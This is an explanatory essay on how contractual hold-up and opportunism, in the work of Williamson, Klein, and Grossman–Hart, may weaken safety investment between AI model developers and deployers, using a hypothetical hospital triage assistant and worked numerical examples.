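# Opportunism, Hold-Up and Safety Investment Between AI Developers and Deployers

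## What is the claim that hold-up weakens AI safety work?

Hold-up, a problem in the economics of contracts, arises when a trading partner can expropriate part of the return on a relationship-specific investment after the investor has made it (Che and Sákovics, 2006, *The Hold-up Problem*). Such an investment pays off only in dealings with that partner, who can later use this to press for better terms. Economists including Oliver Williamson and Benjamin Klein developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why a manufacturer buys some of its parts and makes others itself. They had in mind investments such as car-body plants and printing presses.

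The same reasoning may apply to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A hospital, bank or software firm that builds on such a model has to do a lot of work to make it safe for its purpose, and much of that work may be worth little with any other model. If the supplier can later exploit this dependence, the firm has a reason to do less of the work. The supplier may also have a reason to do less safety work for a single customer.

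### Developers, deployers and the routes between them

A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a frontier model and supplies access to it. A deployer is a firm that builds a product or an internal process on a developer's model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms, with the search company Perplexity and the coding company Cursor as its deployers. The EU's AI Act separates model providers, system providers and deployers, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Under the Act, a hospital that builds its own assistant and uses it on its patients would probably be both a system provider and a deployer.

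Companies often have several roles. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. They used more than 13,000 public documents to map links among about 9,700 organisations. The map leaves out private deals, where one would look for the terms between a developer and a large customer.

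A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that set the strength of the connections in its network and so determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from closed-weight models, which customers can use only through the supplier's servers.

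The simplest way for a deployer to use a closed model is through the developer's own API, an interface that lets the deployer's software send requests and receive answers. Cloud companies also resell models, which puts a third company between the developer and the deployer. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both routes in one experiment in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, reaching Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API and GPT-6.1 Sol through Microsoft's Azure cloud. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and runs on another's computers, while a client firm adds the guardrails. Each organisation can generally see and control only the part it manages.

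Hosted fine-tuning ties developers and deployers more closely. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. In the hosted form, the developer supplies the model and the computing, while the deployer supplies the data and the expertise. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data and sell them as assistants for attorneys. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to the company's notice, which a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base model.

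A deployer with enough bargaining power may instead negotiate its own prices, support and testing in a partnership. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists exclusive partnerships as a form of supply, alongside public release and restricted API access.

### The safety work on a triage assistant

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group builds a triage assistant on one developer's model, which it uses through the API. Patients describe their symptoms in a chat window, and the assistant asks follow-up questions, then proposes how urgently each patient needs care and where. The example is plausible. When OpenAI (2026) announced its healthcare products, it named HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai among the first hospital customers for its ready-made assistant, and said that thousands of organisations had configured its API to comply with the US health-privacy law.

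The group's safety work begins with tests on its own cases. Staff run the records of past patients whose outcomes they know through the assistant and count how often it sends a patient with a heart attack to the slow queue. A developer's general medical benchmark can't replace these tests, because the group's patients, languages and referral rules differ from those the benchmark reflects. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry coalition, advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, how they evaluated its biases, and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the local setting.

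The group then writes standing instructions for when the model should send someone straight to an emergency department, and adds filters that block answers outside the assistant's remit. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that builders test their own product against attacks, for instance by entering text meant to override the instructions. It also advises limiting what users can enter, having people review outputs before anyone acts on them, and giving those reviewers access to the original material. In the triage case, a nurse would see the patient's own words as well as the assistant's summary.

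Once the assistant is live, the group logs its conversations and regularly checks samples of them. It needs a fallback, such as a staffed telephone line, for when the model is down or its answers look wrong, and a channel for reporting faults to the developer. The Joint Commission and its partner want that channel to run in both directions, because an unannounced model update can suddenly change the assistant's performance and require the hospital to make an unplanned check.

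All of this is safety-specific integration, meaning work that makes a given model safe in a given use. The developer can also contribute by training the model for safety in medical use, documenting the known failures, providing engineers to answer the hospital's questions, and responding when something goes wrong. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries reviewed over 600,000 model outputs for its health work, and that physicians also led rounds of red teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the model fail. That work serves every medical customer. An investment in training the model on one hospital group's own triage protocol would be far more exposed to the loss of that customer.

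Some of the developer's safety work also gives it the power to cut off a deployer's access. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk, warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly score high, and stops its access if they continue, usually after seven days. A hospital has good reason to want its supplier to catch misuse, but it would also have to plan for being cut off by mistake.

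Developers and deployers cannot easily do each other's part of the safety work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use the models, while users know how they will use them but may not know the failure modes.

### Sunk cost, quasi-rent and outside option

Suppose the hospital group spends $900,000 on this work before launch. The money is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover it. Of this, $300,000 goes on things that would serve with any model, such as collecting past cases and setting up the telephone line. The other $600,000 goes on instructions, filters and test runs fitted to how this model behaves, and the group would have to spend that sum again if it moved to a rival. Only the $600,000 is a relationship-specific investment, which is a sunk investment worth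 more with the present partner than in its next best use.

The group's outside option is what it would get if it left the developer. If a rival offers an equally good model at the same price, leaving would cost the group $600,000. This is the quasi-rent, the part of the investment's return that the group would lose by switching developers. It is also roughly the most that the developer could add to its charges over the life of the assistant before the group would be better off leaving.

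The outside option can also be to stop using an assistant. If the assistant's remaining benefit to the group, after fees, were only $400,000, the group would shut it down rather than pay for a second integration, and the quasi-rent would be $400,000.

The term "quasi-rent" has a wider and a narrower sense. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) distinguishes them using the example of a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day and pays $1,500 a day to run it, which leaves $4,000. The press would be worth $1,000 a day if it were moved elsewhere, so the whole quasi-rent is $3,000 a day. But a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands, so the first publisher can push the price down by at most $2,000 before the owner changes customers. The hospital's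 $600,000 corresponds to that $2,000, the part that a partner can take.

Klein and colleagues stress that this does not require a monopoly. Even if many developers compete for the hospital's business before it chooses one, the quasi-rent appears once the hospital has fitted its safety work to that developer.

### The five links

*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) comes close to stating the whole argument for AI. It studies firms that build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) on somebody else's platform. Xie calls these firms developers, but they are deployers in the sense used above. They sink money into workflows, tool connections, testing and task records. The platform then resets its terms, and firms that expect this invest less. The paper is mainly about what the agents can do, and testing is only one of the investments it covers. The claim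 that hold-up weakens safety work needs five things to be true.

1. The safety work is specific. A good part of it must lose its value when the deployer changes developer. Xu and colleagues describe one way this could happen: a deployer's staff gradually learn a model's strengths, its failure modes and the best ways to adapt it, and the more they have learned, the more it costs to start again with an unfamiliar one.

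2. The contract leaves the return open. An incomplete contract is one that does not settle, in terms a court can enforce, what happens in every relevant circumstance. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, regards all real contracts as incomplete to some degree. The hospital's agreement might fix the price for a year and leave open who pays for retesting when the developer replaces the model. Nor would a contract that froze everything be a good one, since computing costs change and, as Xie notes, a tool may turn out to be unsafe.

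3. One party can take part of that return later. The developer could raise its fees, restrict access to data or favour a rival product of its own. It could also start charging for support that the hospital had counted on. The threat can run the other way: if the developer has paid for training on the group's own protocol, the group can demand a discount and threaten to leave. Williamson put such conduct down to opportunism, "self-interest seeking with guile", though Klein denies that a hold-up has to involve any deceit.

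4. The investor foresees this. Yao and colleagues give a small example in which a supplier pays $8,000 to adapt a unit for one customer and nobody else wants it. The customer then offers $1,000. The supplier accepts, because a loss of $7,000 is better than a loss of $8,000. A supplier who sees this coming does not adapt the unit. One who fails to see it makes the investment and suffers for it, which is bad luck for the supplier but no reduction in investment.

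5. The investor therefore does less. A set of tests that costs $100,000 and returns $150,000 is a bad purchase for a hospital that expects to keep only half the return. "Less" can mean two things here, however. Klein and colleagues predict less *specific* investment, and a hospital could respond by moving its budget to tests and filters that work with any model. Whether patients would then be less safe depends on how much protection the fitted work gives that the general work cannot.

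### Too little by which standard?

Whether firms do too little safety work depends on the amount it is compared with. The benchmark closest to the economics of hold-up is what a single owner of both firms would spend if it cared only about their joint profit. By this standard, the $100,000 set of tests is worth buying, because it adds $50,000 to joint profit whichever firm ends up with the money. If the hospital doesn't buy the tests because it fears later demands, the two firms together are $50,000 worse off.

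Social welfare also includes the effects on everyone else. Suppose a different set of tests costs $100,000, returns $80,000 to the two firms together, and prevents $60,000 of harm to patients and their families that neither firm would have had to pay for. The firms would skip these tests even if they trusted each other completely, although society would gain $40,000 from them. The harm to patients is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the contract, and better terms between the hospital and the developer would not make either firm bear it.

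Safety spending can also be excessive by one benchmark and too low by another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing firms. It compares their safety spending with the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit and with the level best for "market welfare", a measure centred on economic outcomes. Competition generally drives the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit. Their spending is excessive by that standard, but a patient might still reasonably want more. Even market welfare is narrower than the welfare of society, and Tsoy confines the model to lower-impact errors. With catastrophic harms, most of the victims would probably be people who had never dealt with either firm.

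## What did Williamson mean by opportunism, and does hold-up require it?

Williamson defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile" in his 1975 book *Markets and Hierarchies*. *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* (Hodgson, 2004) quotes his accompanying remark that economic man is "a much more subtle and devious creature" than economists usually assume.

Ten years later, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) spelled out what guile covers. Lying, stealing and cheating are the blatant forms, but he thought subtler deceit was more common. The idea centres on incomplete or distorted disclosure, especially "calculated efforts to mislead, distort, disguise, obfuscate, or otherwise confuse". This can happen before a contract, as when a sick person buys insurance without mentioning the illness (adverse selection), or after it, as when an insured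 driver stops locking the car (moral hazard). Williamson wanted one everyday word for both, partly because he found the technical terms discouraged people from looking further.

He also ranked motives by strength. The weakest is obedience, where people carry out a plan without pursuing any interest of their own. He remarked that robots meet this standard, though only within a limited range. Simple self-interest, the usual assumption in textbooks of the time, is stronger. A self-interested party uses every advantage it has, including a monopoly, but answers questions truthfully and does what it agreed to do. Opportunism is the strongest, because an opportunist may also lie or break agreements. A developer with no rivals could therefore charge a hospital a very high price out of simple self-interest, as long as it was honest about what it was selling and kept to the deal.

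Williamson assumed that "some individuals are opportunistic some of the time", and that it is hard to tell in advance which ones. In *Opportunism and its Critics*, Williamson (1993) added that most people in business give little thought to opportunism most of the time, partly because they are well socialised and partly because safeguards are already in place. Those safeguards protect the honest majority from the few who would take advantage of them. A hospital's lawyers can therefore ask an AI developer for a cap on prices without suspecting the people they have met there of dishonesty.

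### Why a promise to cooperate is not enough

Williamson paired opportunism with bounded rationality, an idea he took from Herbert Simon. People mean to act rationally, but they can foresee, work out and write down only so much, so their contracts have gaps. Williamson argued that bounded rationality alone would do little harm, because the parties could add a "general clause" to any contract. Each would promise to disclose everything relevant, to follow whatever course of action gave the largest joint profit, and to divide the gains in a ratio fixed at the start.

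Suppose the developer retires the model that the hospital group's triage assistant runs on, and the contract doesn't specify who pays for retesting. Under a general clause that both sides could rely on, the developer would explain what had changed, and the two would choose the tests with the greatest joint value and split the bill by the agreed ratio. The gap in the contract would add no cost beyond that of the tests.

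Such a promise is easy to make. The trouble is that it does not enforce itself, and a court or arbitrator has difficulty establishing what a firm knew and whether it said so. Williamson set out the four possible combinations in 1985:

| | Unlimited foresight and calculation | Bounded rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **No opportunism** | No contracting problem | A general promise to cooperate fills the gaps |
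| **Opportunism** | A contract covers every event in advance | Serious contractual difficulties |

The economist Richard Langlois objected that bounded rationality alone explains the problem, since parties who could foresee everything would leave nothing for an opportunist to exploit. Williamson agreed about perfect foresight but replied that parties with limited foresight would also be safe if they kept their promises.

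Changing circumstances also matter, because if nothing ever changed, a court could hold both sides to the original terms. A contract becomes hard to enforce once one side needs to adapt it, or can plausibly claim that it does. In AI supply, both sides can make that claim when a new model arrives.

### From many bidders to two dependent parties

A buyer may choose a supplier through open competition, and the two firms may end up unable to do without each other easily. Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation". It happens when the parties make durable investments that are specific to their dealings, because rivals can then no longer compete on equal terms. A long relationship alone doesn't cause it, since a supplier of a standard product may keep a customer for twenty years by matching its rivals' offers every time.

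Some of these investments build up without anyone deciding to make them. Staff on both sides learn the work, develop a shared shorthand and come to trust one another. In the triage case, the group's nurses might learn to describe a fault so that the developer's engineers can reproduce it, and the engineers might learn which faults the nurses consider dangerous. A rival developer would have to build this knowledge and trust from scratch.

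The parties often depend on each other, and Williamson traced the damage to this mutual dependence. Both gain from adapting well to new circumstances, but each wants as much of the gain as it can get every time they adapt. They may haggle until they have used up much of the benefit, or the party with a good idea may keep quiet about it. A hospital that sees how a small change to the model would reduce missed emergencies might hesitate to ask for it if it expects the developer to use the request to renegotiate the price.

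### Price, hazard and safeguard

In 1993 Williamson modeled an exchange in which the parties settle three quantities together: the price *p*, the hazard *k* that comes with a specific investment, and the safeguard *s* against it. He assumed that suppliers compete, are indifferent to risk, and charge just enough to break even on average. Under these assumptions, there are three cases.

- **Node A:** *k* = 0 and *s* = 0. The product is generic, either side can walk away at no cost, and competition is protection enough.
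- **Node B:** *k* > 0 and *s* = 0. The supplier has made a specific investment with no protection, so it charges extra for the risk.
- **Node C:** *k* > 0 and *s* > 0. The hazard is the same as at B, but the buyer has provided a safeguard, so the price is lower than at B.

As an invented example, suppose a developer must spend $200,000 to train its model on the hospital group's own triage protocol. It will earn the money back through later fees if the group stays, but it sees a one-in-four chance that the group will leave first. At node B, it would want to charge an extra $50,000 at the start to break even. If the group agreed to pay $160,000 on leaving early, the developer would have only $40,000 at risk, and the extra charge would fall to $10,000. That reduction only moves a payment from one date to another, but the exit fee would also make the group less likely to leave, or to threaten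 to, which would be a real saving for the two firms.

When the deployer makes the investment, the buyer bears the hazard. The hospital group with $600,000 of work fitted to one model should be willing to pay more for access if the developer has credibly promised not to reopen the terms than if the developer remains free to do so.

This means that fear of hold-up may not lead directly to less safety work. If both sides foresee the hazard, they may adjust the price, agree on a safeguard, choose general-purpose technology that either could use elsewhere, or make no deal. But an initial discount does not by itself give the hospital a reason to invest later, a point formalized in models of hold-up.

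Williamson concluded from the scheme that a wise prince gives and receives "credible commitments", which are promises backed by something that would leave whoever breaks them worse off. He called Machiavelli's advice a primitive response. Machiavelli had told princes to break their word when it suited them, because others would do the same.

### Honest error and disagreement

Hodgson accepts that opportunism exists and disputes only the claim that contracts would work smoothly without it. He traces an instruction through four steps. One person puts an intention into words, usually as a summary. Another interprets the words, decides how far to comply, and acts, with results that may differ from the plan. Meaning can shift at each step, but only the decision about compliance involves guile. Even then, the second person may depart from the instruction for another reason, such as a moral objection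 or a belief that it will hurt the company.

In his example, a British assistant at an American company brought a document to her boss's attention, and the boss told her to "post it". She thought this meant mailing it, but the boss wanted it on the notice board.

The same thing could easily happen between a hospital and a developer. A contract might require the developer to announce any "material change" to the model. The developer's engineers might take this to mean a change that breaks customers' software, while the hospital means any change that affects how the assistant ranks chest pain. Patients could be harmed even though neither side deceived the other. Penalties for concealment would not help much, so the two sides would do better to agree on a set of test cases and a threshold for reporting.

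Williamson had answered part of this objection in 1985. He granted that honest people with limited foresight would miss opportunities and make mistakes, but he denied that putting both parties under one owner would cure those failings, and so concluded that they could not explain why firms replace markets. Hodgson disagrees because a firm may be better than a market at building shared language and aims, and he suggests that Japanese companies owed some of their success to this. Which effect matters more is an empirical question. Hodgson argues only about what is possible and does not measure how often misunderstandings cause contracts to fail.

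The dispute has continued. Foss and Weber (2016), in *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat*, trace costly conflict to the biases and mental frames that come with different kinds of hierarchy. Lumineau and Verbeke (2016), in *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat*, welcome the attempt and observe that critics had attacked Williamson's assumption for decades without making much progress on an alternative.

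Hodgson's point matters for AI safety mainly because bad safety work where model and product meet may come from confusion and be mistaken for hold-up. But confusion can also lead to something like hold-up. If the hospital and the developer each sincerely believe that the other should pay for retesting, they may fight over the bill as hard as two opportunists would, and a hospital that expects the fight has a reason to invest less.

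### Suspicion and social ties

Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran criticized the theory more harshly in 1996, arguing that it is bad for practice because managers who expect opportunism help to produce it. They began with a joke about two hikers who find a tiger near their tent. One reaches for his running shoes, explaining that he only has to outrun his friend. Ghoshal and Moran argued that people who think about each other in this way end up worse off.

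There is some evidence for the mechanism. *Opportunism in Interfirm Relationships* (Wathne and Heide, 2000) describes how the owner of the 7-Eleven franchise in Japan used networked cash registers to track its franchisees' sales and how their managers spent their time. One operator compared it to living under constant surveillance. The paper also cites two studies of independent firms in which resentment of monitoring may have encouraged opportunism. But another study found less opportunism in sales forces that belonged to the company than in independent ones. Wathne and Heide explain the difference by arguing that employees accept monitoring as part of the job, while an independent firm may see it as a breach of its understanding with the other firm. This is evidence that control can backfire, but it doesn't establish that believing in opportunism is enough to cause it.

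In a reply quoted in *The hikers & the tiger*, Williamson said that Ghoshal and Moran had told a "myopic contracting story". A hiker who knows about tigers takes precautions before setting out and learns more about any companion he does not know. But Williamson conceded something close to their point in Hodgson and Gindis (2007), *An Interview with Oliver Williamson*, where he said that trying to quantify everything can turn give and take into "adversarialness", and that some matters are better left informal. If a developer demands to inspect every log, its customers might stop volunteering their mistakes.

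The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1985 that social relations do more to produce trust in economic life than contracts and other formal arrangements. Later sociologists went further and held that mutual dependence itself promotes trust. Williamson replied that his theory could include norms and customs as part of the environment that makes one form of contract cheaper than another. But when a firm cooperates because it has calculated that the other side will perform, he thought "credible commitment" was a better description than "trust".

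Williamson was more positive about personal ties in his earlier book. He wrote that the people who handle a relationship day to day may refuse to exploit the letter of a contract against its spirit, and he cited research on freight transport in which personal honour protected specialised deals. A hospital with a named engineering contact at the developer may have some of this protection, but a small firm that signed up for API access on a web page probably has very little.

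### Hold-up from ordinary self-interest

The economist Peter Klein (2006), in *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?*, asks whether the word is needed. (He is not the Benjamin Klein who helped develop the theory of hold-up.) He notes that Benjamin Klein, Crawford and Alchian in 1978, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, did without the word and assumed only that people do the best they can for themselves.

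In the 1978 paper's printing press example, described earlier, the publisher and the owner both know that the owner would lose $2,000 a day by taking the press to somebody else. If no enforceable term stops the publisher from asking for a lower price, it can ask openly and get it, without either side lying or hiding anything.

Peter Klein thinks that "opportunism" was a useful term in 1975, when economists often assumed that people kept to the rules. Williamson quoted one economist's complaint that nobody in the standard models embezzled funds or robbed banks. Klein argues that economists have since come to treat lying and promise-breaking as ordinary ways of pursuing self-interest, so a separate word now "probably confuses more than it clarifies". Joe Mahoney objected in the comments on Klein's essay that people who break the rules call for many more safeguards than people who follow them.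 Klein replied that he and Mahoney were saying much the same thing. Klein also quotes Williamson's defence of the word, which was that using it helps people avoid "contractual naivete" and look for hazards and ways to reduce them.

So hold-up can happen without deceit, but only if nobody can rely on a general clause, meaning an open-ended promise to share the gains fairly. Whether a firm that openly breaks such a promise should count as an opportunist depends on how broadly one defines opportunism.

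Wathne and Heide use Williamson's 1991 distinction between blatant and lawful opportunism. Blatant opportunism involves deceit or the breach of an explicit contract. They cite a press account that the car-seat maker Lear won the contract for the 1996 Ford Taurus while concealing a severe shortage of engineers. Lawful opportunism violates an understanding between the parties without breaking a formal term. In the late 1980s, Taco Bell opened small stands that threatened to take customers from franchisees who had already sunk money into their restaurants. No contract forbade the stands, but they went against what the franchisees had expected when they invested.

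While some economists count any seizure of quasi-rents as opportunism, Wathne and Heide count taking advantage of a locked-in partner as opportunism only if it violates a norm against doing so in that relationship. Without such a norm, it may be ordinary hard bargaining. It is still hold-up whether or not it violates a norm, because the investor loses the same money.

### Three AI cases

In a first case, the developer of the triage model finds that its new version misses more emergencies when patients write in Spanish, and releases it without saying so. This deliberate silence is guile, but it is not yet hold-up, because the developer has not used the hospital's sunk work to win better terms. The silence would endanger patients just as much at a hospital that could switch models overnight. The developer would be engaging in hold-up if it later admitted the fault and charged a dependent hospital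 heavily for the repair.

In another case, the contract lets the developer change its prices on 60 days' notice. The developer openly announces an increase that will cost the group $500,000 over the assistant's remaining life. Leaving would cost the group $600,000, so it stays. This can be a clear hold-up even though the developer has deceived nobody. One test is whether the developer would have charged the same to a customer that was free to leave. If the increase only covers higher computing costs that every supplier faces, the group's dependence does little to explain it. If the two firms had a shared understanding that prices would follow costs, and the developer ignored it, Wathne and Heide would call the conduct lawful opportunism. To protect itself, the group would need a price commitment or a cheaper way to leave. Better monitoring would not help, because the group already knows what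 is happening.

The deployer can also be the opportunistic party. Suppose a software firm learns that some customers use its writing tool to produce scam messages. The developer's terms require the firm to report this, but it doesn't, and it removes the details that would reveal the scams before the requests reach the model. This is blatant opportunism, and the developer would benefit from better monitoring. It is hold-up only if the firm also exploits an investment the developer has sunk into the relationship, for instance by threatening to abandon a costly custom model if the developer enforces its rules. Dependence may still help explain the concealment, because a firm whose product works with only one model has more to lose from an honest report than a firm that could switch suppliers within a week.

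## How does the threat of hold-up reduce investment?

A hold-up moves money between two firms and does not by itself destroy any. If the developer of the triage model raises its charges by $500,000 and the hospital group pays, their combined wealth is unchanged. The threat of hold-up can weaken safety work only if some value is lost in the process, and economists differ about when that happens. In Williamson's theory, the loss comes mostly after the firms have signed a contract, while they haggle over changes. In the later theory of Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, it comes before they trade, when each firm decides how much to invest. Many accounts of hold-up conflate the two theories.

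### Haggling afterwards, caution beforehand

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) treats adaptation to change as the main purpose of economic organisation and warns that dependence between firms risks "costly maladaptations". Suppose the developer replaces the triage model and the new version needs $40,000 of tests, which both firms know are worth the money. If they spend four months arguing over the bill, the assistant runs untested during that time, even if the hospital built everything it should have at the start.

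*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) rules this out by assumption. In its model, the two firms know the same things, renegotiate at no cost once circumstances become clear, and always reach the outcome with the largest joint value, so the tests would go ahead the next morning. The only loss is that the hospital built fewer filters, because it knew it would one day have to bargain over the return on them. Economists call this the property-rights theory because the bargaining depends on who owns what.

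Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the lecture, set out the contrast and add a small model of the haggling side. A buyer chooses between an independent supplier and its own division. The independent supplier works harder to cut costs, but design changes are more expensive to arrange with it. In their numerical example, specificity and contract incompleteness each range from 0 to 1, and the independent supplier is the better choice if their product is below 0.5. With specificity of 0.8, the buyer should therefore choose the independent supplier if incompleteness is 0.5 and its own division if incompleteness is 0.7. Specificity is fixed in this model, and nobody chooses how much to invest in the specific asset.

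The two camps also disagree about how firms behave. Williamson complained in a footnote to his lecture that some economists believe costless renegotiation "accurately describes contracting in practice". Klein is closer to those economists' view, since he expects two firms with similar information to settle without much waste. However, he also describes one dispute that dragged on.

The claim that firms invest too little therefore rests mainly on the property-rights theory and on the 1978 prediction of Klein and colleagues that firms would avoid specific investments. Klein and colleagues also expected firms to spend money on their bargaining position, as when a publisher keeps a standby press that it would not otherwise need. A hospital might keep a second developer's model on standby for the same reason. This spending is wasteful in their terms, but the second model would also serve as a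 fallback during an outage, so some of the spending would improve safety.

The two theories place the damage at different times. If Williamson is right, safety work should be worst after a change of model, when repairs are slow and disputed. If the property-rights theory is right, firms should do too little of it from the start, even if they never have a dispute.

### A worked example

Let *x* be the amount of safety effort that the hospital tailors to one developer's model. The effort costs *x*²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before, and it is worth 12*x* as long as the hospital stays with that developer. A single owner of both firms would add effort until the next unit cost as much as the 12 it was worth, which happens at *x* = 12. The effort would then be worth 144 and cost 72, leaving a joint surplus of 72.

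Now let the firms be separate, and suppose that the hospital would lose a share *s* of the value if it left. Its work would be worth 12(1 − *s*)*x* elsewhere, so staying creates a gain of 12*sx*. The contract does not say who gets this gain, and the firms split it equally. The hospital receives

12(1 − *s*)*x* + ½ × 12*sx* = 12(1 − *s*/2)*x*

and pays the whole cost of the effort, so it stops at *x* = 12(1 − *s*/2).

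If the work is useless with any other developer, *s* is 1 and the hospital stops at 6 units of effort. The joint surplus falls from 72 to 54. The next unit of effort would cost a little over 6 and be worth 12 to the two firms together, but the hospital would receive only 6.

The hospital never leaves in this example, but its effort still falls because the value of leaving determines the terms on which it stays. Grossman and Hart make the same point about their own model, where each manager puts 50 percent of the weight on an outcome that never occurs.

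An upfront discount would not increase the hospital's effort. Developers competing for the hospital's business could foresee that the winner will later take 36 of the 72 that six units of effort are worth, and they might offer up to 36 in advance. A discount of 36 would leave the hospital with 54 instead of 18. But the discount doesn't depend on how much effort the hospital later makes, so the hospital would still stop at six units. The loss of 18 would therefore remain, and competition would only affect which firm bears it.

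A small amount of specificity reduces the joint surplus only slightly. With *s* = 0.2, the hospital's effort is 10.8 and the joint surplus is 71.28, a loss of 1 percent. The loss is small because the 1.2 units of effort that the hospital leaves out would have added an average of only 0.6 each to the surplus. The last of them would have cost almost 12 to produce a value of 12.

The same reasoning works for any division of the gain. If the developer takes a share *f*, the hospital's effort is 12(1 − *fs*), which is 12*fs* units short of the efficient amount. The missing units would have added 6*fs* each on average, so the loss is 72(*fs*)², which is a fraction (*fs*)² of the surplus.

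| Value lost on leaving (*s*) | Developer's share of the gain (*f*) | Effort | Joint surplus | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 71.28 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 67.5 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 69.12 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 54 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 13.68 | 81% |

So hold-up is a serious problem for the two firms only when a large share of the work is specific and the developer can take a large share of the gain. Halving either share cuts the loss by three quarters.

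The loss to patients can be much larger. Suppose that each unit of effort also spares patients 4 of harm that neither firm would have to pay for. When effort falls from 12 to 10.8, the firms lose 0.72 and the patients lose 4.8. Even 12 was below the best level for society, so the units of effort the firms cut were still valuable to everyone else.

The formula also depends on effort being divisible. The set of tests from the earlier example, which costs $100,000 and returns $150,000, is all or nothing. The hospital buys it as long as *fs* is below one third, and specificity then causes no loss. If *fs* is higher, the hospital buys nothing and the firms lose the $50,000 net gain.

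Finally, suppose the hospital can choose either fitted filters or general ones, but not both. General filters work with any model and cost the same per unit, but are worth only 9 per unit instead of 12. If *s* is 1 and the firms split the gain equally, fitted work leaves the hospital with 18. General work leaves it with 40.5, because it does 9 units and keeps their full value, so it chooses the general filters. This shift would be hard to detect in a safety budget, because someone who counted only effort would see a moderate fall from 12 units to 9 and miss the drop in the work's value from 144 to 81.

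### Ownership and residual control

The hospital's work loses value when the hospital leaves because the developer controls the model. Grossman and Hart divide the rights over an asset into those that a contract lists and the "residual" rights to decide everything else, and define ownership as holding the residual rights. In one of their examples, a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book from a printer. If the book sells well and the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one. Similarly, if a contract for an AI model does not specify how long the current version will stay available, the developer decides.

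Listing every right in advance is often impractical. Grossman and Hart describe a power station next to a coal mine whose boiler works badly on impure coal. There are too many possible impurities to list in a contract, though it may later be obvious that ash is the problem. If the station owns the mine, it can order coal from a part of the mine with less ash, whereas if the mine owns the station, it can have the boiler altered.

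Buying the other firm only partly solves the problem, because the buyer gains control that the seller loses. When the station buys the mine, the mine's manager has less to bargain with and so less reason to invest in running it well. In Grossman and Hart's model, the buyer may even invest too much. They conclude that the firm whose investment matters more should own both sets of assets, and that the firms should stay separate if both investments matter.

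Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, find underinvestment under every pattern of ownership. They get this cleaner result partly by assuming that a person's extra investment is worth most when everyone works together with all the assets, and that one person's investment never makes another's less worthwhile. The second assumption may not hold for safety. A developer's record of known failures makes the hospital's tests more useful, but better safety training may leave less for the hospital's filters to catch. In that case, when one firm cuts back, the other has a reason to do more.

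Hart and Moore use a luxury yacht to illustrate how ownership affects investment. A chef can learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100, and a tycoon, the only possible customer, would value it at 240. If the skipper, who is easy to replace, owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's consent and the tycoon's money. The three split the value equally, so the chef expects 80, which is less than his cost, and he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon or the chef owns the yacht, the skipper has no say. The chef then splits the value with only the tycoon and expects 120, so he learns it.

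A cloud company that resells a model could be in the skipper's position. If the hospital can reach the model only through one reseller, and the developer, the reseller and the hospital share the gain equally, then *f* rises from one half to two thirds. With *s* = 1, the hospital's effort falls from 6 to 4 and the joint surplus falls from 54 to 40. If several cloud companies sell the same model, the hospital can replace the reseller, and this additional loss disappears.

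The assets can be intangible. Hart and Moore define ownership as the right to exclude others from using an asset, and a developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers has that right. Grossman and Hart apply their theory to an insurance agent's list of clients. If the insurer owns the list, it can make its policies less attractive and deprive the agent of the renewal commissions meant to reward good service, whereas an agent who owns the list can move the clients to another insurer. The hospital's closest equivalent is its collection of test cases and logs. If it can take these to another developer, *s* is lower than if they stay on the first developer's platform.

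Ownership has less effect when the value is in people. Grossman and Hart point out that a client who buys a one-lawyer firm may be no better able than before to make the lawyer perform a special service. Some of the most useful knowledge about how a model fails on triage cases will be in the heads of a few nurses and engineers, and neither firm can own that knowledge.

### Contracts that could restore the incentive

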